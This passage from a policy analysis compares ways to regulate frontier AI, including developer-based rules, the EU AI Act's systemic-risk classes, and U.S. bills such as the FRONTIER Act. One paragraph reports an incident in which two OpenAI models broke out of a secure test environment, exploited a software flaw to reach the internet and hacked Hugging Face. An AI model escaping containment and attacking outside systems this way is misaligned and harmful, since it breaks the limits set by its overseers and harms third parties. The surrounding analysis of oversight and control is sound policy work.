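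Developers of open-weight models may earn little from a release, so they have less money to pay for a review. Officials also have good reason to review these models more thoroughly, because a release can't be undone. If every fine-tuned version also needed its own approval, universities, hobbyists and small businesses would need permission for work that might cost them a few hundred dollars in computing. The EU's one-third rule exempts almost all of them.

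Delay harms users in ways that are harder to see. A hospital that wants a better model to find flaws in its software stays exposed during the review, while attackers can use any model already available. Early access for trusted partners reduces this harm for the organizations officials choose. Users can also switch to a competitor's model, which reduces the harm to them but makes the delay more expensive for the developer.

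### Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these decisions by regulating the largest AI developers. In 2025 they counted five to ten U.S. companies capable of building frontier systems, few enough that a regulator could get to know each of them.

Their main argument is that much of the risk comes from how a company operates. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. The developer might also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Testing the developer's latest model would not reveal either failure.

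Models can also be dangerous inside the company that develops them. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own review, but the company could create a serious risk by using them together. Similarly, when a company uses a model to trade on financial markets, the risks depend on its staff and other software as well as the model.

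An incident in July 2026 supports this argument. According to Stan, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Uuk (2026), summarizing *New York Times* reporting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes that enforcement in the EU was uncertain because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. An inspection of OpenAI's security might have made the test environment more secure, but a decision about whether to release a model wouldn't have.

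Legislators would also need to revise a rule about companies less often than a rule about models, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. Around the time Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, OpenAI introduced a reasoning model, o1. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly used less training compute than the bill's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

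A developer-based rule can also avoid the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous propensities it has found in the models it is training, storing or using. The reports would also describe the company's tests and precautions. Between reports, the company would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. It would have the same duty whether it called the change a new model, an update or a new system.

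### Choosing the companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test counts what a company spent on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend in the current one. They present the figure only as an illustration. Lawmakers could instead count only spending on computing, or cover companies that exceed either of two thresholds. They could also combine a spending threshold with a compute threshold, so that the rule covers only big spenders that have trained a very large model.

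At a minimum, a covered company might have to disclose how it trains, tests and guards its models. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. Under the strictest rules, officials could inspect AI companies continuously, as they do nuclear plants.

A company might try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. Banking regulators, for example, look at who controls a firm, and under labor law, connected businesses can count as a single employer. With so few companies near the frontier, an attempt to split one up would also be easy to notice. This answer is convincing for well-known companies, but less so for a new laboratory that reports little about its finances.

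The objection that dangerous abilities may spread to small companies is harder for them, and they admit that they have no very good answer to it. They argue that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks and need their own rules. To limit the risks from everyone else, they suggest protecting critical infrastructure from attacks that use AI, and perhaps a separate set of company rules if only a manageable number of firms had the dangerous models. They think it might also become necessary to restrict who can use or possess powerful models, but they worry about what this would do to personal liberty and doubt it would work without international cooperation.

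### Objections to revenue and spending tests

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy questioned whether general facts about a developer, such as its size, make good thresholds. A large company may do little advanced AI work, while a small one may build a model that millions of people use. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test avoids the first problem because it counts only spending on general-purpose AI, but it doesn't solve the second.

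A revenue test can also miss a laboratory that raises billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to build superhuman AI, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product. With so little revenue, a company like this would avoid the safety framework and annual audit that Illinois requires of large developers. A spending test works better for such companies, and the FRONTIER Act counts development spending as well as revenue.

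But a developer can do a lot of training for less than $1 billion a year. Assuming a chip like those in the Commission's example rents for $2 an hour, training the hypothetical model B, which takes 2.8 million chip-hours, would cost about $5.6 million. B's developer could do this more than 170 times a year without reaching $1 billion. Training model A would cost about $224 million, so even A's developer could stay below the limit if it spent little on staff and experiments.

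Lawmakers could set a lower limit, but it would cover more startups. They would also have to decide how to count free computing from a cloud company, salaries paid partly in shares, and government support for foreign developers. A limit fixed in dollars will cover more companies as the industry grows, and it may also miss a growing number of capable models as training becomes cheaper. Compute thresholds have the same two problems, though companies' budgets probably change less abruptly than training methods.

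The most serious objection is that a purely developer-based rule may leave nobody outside the company to decide whether a particular release is safe. Suppose A's developer has excellent security, honest managers and a thorough risk process, and plans to publish A's weights. An inspector could approve of everything about the company and still think releasing this model was a mistake. Ball and Ramakrishnan's plan would require the company to disclose the decision, but that requirement alone wouldn't let officials stop the release. Good company practices also can't guarantee a safe model, since one developer's models can behave differently from one another, as they did in the vending-machine simulation.

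### Which burdens disappear and which only move

Under developer-based rules, officials don't have to add up training operations or decide whether each modified version is a new model. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model has no duties unless it spends enough to qualify. Large companies know before training that the law covers them.

Such rules also change the cost formula, because the agency's workload depends on the number of companies instead of the number of models. Assigning four supervisors to each of ten companies would take 40 people, about as many as the EU's safety unit has now, and would cost about $18 million a year using IFP's figures. Officials wouldn't have to make another decision for each additional update, and no release would have to wait for one.

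Testing costs mostly move to the developer. Someone still has to test whether a new model can plan work with pathogens or deceives its users, and the company has an interest in reassuring results. Supervisors who want to check its claims will need their own testers, as well as people who understand computer security, staff vetting and company management. The regulator may therefore need a different mix of staff without hiring becoming much easier.

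Regulating the developer also shifts the difficulty of drawing lines to the company. If it must report every "major decision", it has to judge which gains in capability are substantial, and its lawyers will probably ask the regulator for a numerical cutoff. If the regulator gives them a test score, it will have to set a capability threshold after all. Still, a mistake would usually do less harm than under a licensing system, because a company that misjudged one update would remain under supervision and would have to report any dangerous ability it found later.

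A spending test shifts the burden of small but capable models to the public. B's developer saves the cost of compliance, while potential victims bear the risk that B will help someone attack their computers. Officials supervising A's developer would discover that risk only if the company noticed that B had learned from A's outputs and told them.

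## Laws that combine a class with decisions on single models

Lawmakers can combine class rules with model-specific ones. The EU AI Act and the main bills in the US Congress put models or companies in a class, usually with a simple test such as training compute, and then let officials make decisions about individual models.

### Leaving the EU's top class

In the EU, a developer that has notified the European Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP can try to rebut the presumption that the model is among the most capable. According to the Commission's FAQ on the AI Act, the developer could do so with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Pointing to the model's safeguards generally won't work, because the Commission sees safeguards as a way to make a systemic risk acceptable, and a model with an acceptable systemic risk still belongs in the class.

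The duties start when the model crosses the threshold and continue while the Commission considers the developer's argument against the classification. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the class from the date of the decision. The decision can include conditions for reassessing the model later. These conditions matter because the Commission treats every version a developer makes from one pre-training run as the same model. Without them, a developer could get an exemption for a weak early version and keep it after reinforcement learning had made the model much stronger.

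### Adding a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP because of its capabilities or impact. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, training compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. A popular model could therefore qualify without being exceptionally capable.

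A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but must give new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

Two older models show why the law needs ways to both remove models from the class and add them to it. Using Hobbhahn and colleagues' capability score with GPT-4o as the reference, Meta would have had a good case for exempting Llama 3.1 405B, and the Commission would have had one for designating Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

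The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's FAQ doesn't name any model that the Commission has listed, designated or exempted. Companies that modify other developers' models need the list to tell when they become providers themselves. If they can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the amount of training that makes them a provider is 100 times higher for a model with systemic risk than for one without it.

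### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can request documents, get access to a model for testing and require the developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini on WSGR Data Advisor. In serious cases, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer that refuses access or provides inaccurate information. The office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues," discussions with the developer about how it meets the rules.

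The EU system is partly model-specific because officials can recall a single model. Unlike a drug maker, a developer can release its model without permission, and officials must act to stop it.

A developer that put a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 has until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission acknowledges that this grace period could cover a version released today, because versions from the same pre-training run count as one model. Outsiders may be unable to tell which releases qualify, since that can depend on unpublished training details.

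### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines a compute threshold with tests of company size and a power to stop individual models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925. It came from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the rules on frontier models were the most important part of that draft for many developers.

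The July version has three tiers of developers, and each tier adds duties to those of the one below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor each year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
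| Very large frontier developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Have a licensed outside organization assess its risk controls at least every six months |

The compute count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications by the developer. For the reports, the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. One of its examples is publishing the weights, which doesn't change them. This definition is much better suited to finding risky changes than the EU's one-third rule, which is based only on compute. But it is vaguer, so the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria.

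Each model report would describe the model's intended uses and restrictions, any catastrophic risk assessments, and the results of those assessments. If a developer, for security reasons, gave a model only to partners bound by confidentiality rules, the developer could delay publishing the report but would have to send it to the Commerce Department.

The upper tiers regulate the company more than the model. A company must meet both a revenue test and a spending test to enter them, so a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but has no revenue would stay in the lowest tier. The spending test for large developers averages about $333 million a year, a third of the figure Ball and Ramakrishnan used as an illustration.

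The auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, while the licensed organization that does the outside assessment judges whether the company's risk controls are good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard, like the benefit test in drug approval, would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model.

The department would have to revoke an organization's license if models the organization had verified failed to meet the standard, unless it had recommended adequate fixes that the developer ignored. This would give organizations a good reason to be strict, but the bill would also protect them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes.

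### Emergency orders against one model

The most clearly model-specific part of the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with certain weapons, the model committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control over the model.

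The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes orders issued in two stages. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, usually after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. This order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Every order would have to include its basis and the conditions for lifting it.

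A developer would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. The government would have to hand over the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order. However, the secretary or an official the secretary chose would run the hearing. Courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A court could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

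These rules would have improved on the June 2026 export controls in some ways. Anthropic would have received the reasons for the order and the conditions for restoring access, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. But a provisional order could have caused the same 18-day shutdown of Claude Fable 5, which could have ended before the secretary had to decide the appeal or a court could consider the evidence.

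Anthropic's main technical argument, that other AI models could reproduce the attack demonstration, might not have helped either, because the bill excludes risks from already public information only if people can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic could still have argued that the help was publicly available, which matters in another part of the definition.

The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might avoid this limit by citing a different reason, such as use by foreign military intelligence.

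An emergency order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the original developer, related companies, their successors, and people who knew about the order and worked with them. An unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights could probably keep using them.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

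### The competing bills in Congress

By September the FRONTIER Act had six sponsors, three from each party, but had not moved beyond the House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). OpenAI supported key parts of it. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, said a committee vote might not happen until 2027, according to Mark's *No AI regulation until next year* (2026).

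Trahan has since revised the bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Obernolte had not formally joined the new version as of December 4, but the two were still talking. The July version would have barred states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks, while the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

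Its House rival is the SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on November 19 and then a discussion draft. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block unacceptably dangerous ones. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says states could adopt stronger protections.

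The three bills differ partly in when officials would make decisions about individual models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest toward drug-style approval, because developers of advanced models would need a license for each release. SAFE would have officials test models before release but would not generally require approval. Under the July version of FRONTIER, officials would intervene only in an emergency.

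Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but object that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately. None of the bills has passed, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce any that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January.

### Models A and B under four sets of rules

The hypothetical models A and B show how these designs differ. Suppose A's developer had $6 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on AI development over the past three years, and B's developer is a startup. Both sell their models in the EU and the United States.

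| Rules | Model A (2×10^26 FLOP) | Model B (5×10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to have systemic risk, but its developer can contest this | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates it |
| California SB 53 | Covered | Not covered |
| Executive Order 14409 | Covered if the NSA's director decides it qualifies; review is voluntary | Same test, but its developer is less likely to ask |
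| FRONTIER Act, July version | Covered, and officials can issue an emergency order | Not covered, and officials can't add it |

In the EU, A's developer must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. The developer could try to show that A is well behind the best models, but that would be hard if the best model scores 85 on the vulnerability test, where A scores 80. B is below the threshold for systemic risk but above the one for general-purpose models, so its developer must keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. Officials could learn about B this way, but the Act generally exempts open-source models without systemic risk from this duty. The Commission could still designate B as posing systemic risk, although B's score of 35 on planning laboratory work with pathogens would make it harder to argue that B matches the most advanced models overall.

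Under California's SB 53, A's developer must publish a safety framework. It must also publish a transparency report before releasing or modifying the model. It normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The law doesn't require officials to approve A, whatever its score on a hacking test. B's developer has none of these duties because B is below the compute threshold.

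Executive Order 14409 is the only one of the four that would start by testing the models' cyber skills. This gives officials a better chance of recognizing that B is almost as good as A at finding vulnerabilities. But neither developer has to take part, and because the threshold is classified, B's developer might not know that it should ask. B would also reportedly be exempt if its developer published the weights.

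Under the FRONTIER Act, A's developer would be a large frontier developer. It would have to register, hire an auditor and publish a report on A, but it would not need the licensed outside assessment because it spent less than $10 billion. The commerce secretary could suspend A in an emergency, but not B.

The bill would also give A's developer protections that B's developer wouldn't have. Officials could restrict A over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the new procedure, with its deadlines and hearing. Because B isn't a frontier model, officials could still try to restrict it under export controls or another law, with fewer limits.

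### When the first test misses a model

All these systems save money by giving most models little or no individual attention. The weakness of this approach is that even excellent testing can't catch a dangerous model that officials never examine. If f is the share of dangerous models that the first test selects, and d is the share of those that officials then recognize as dangerous, the system catches:

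share caught = f × d

Suppose a compute threshold selects 60 percent of dangerous models, and officials recognize 80 percent of those they examine. They would catch 48 percent overall. Perfect testing would raise this only to 60 percent. If officials instead found half of the models the threshold missed another way, such as by designating individual models, they would catch (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) × 0.8, or 64 percent, with the same tests.

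The EU has such a route, although developers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP don't have to notify the Commission. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has no such route. It would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though the department would have to consider gains in efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower it. Congress would have to change the law to cover a model as efficient as B.

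An executive order based on capability can avoid this problem only if officials test models whose developers don't come forward. Officials could buy access to hosted models and download open ones, but they would usually be testing after release, which may be too late for models with open weights.
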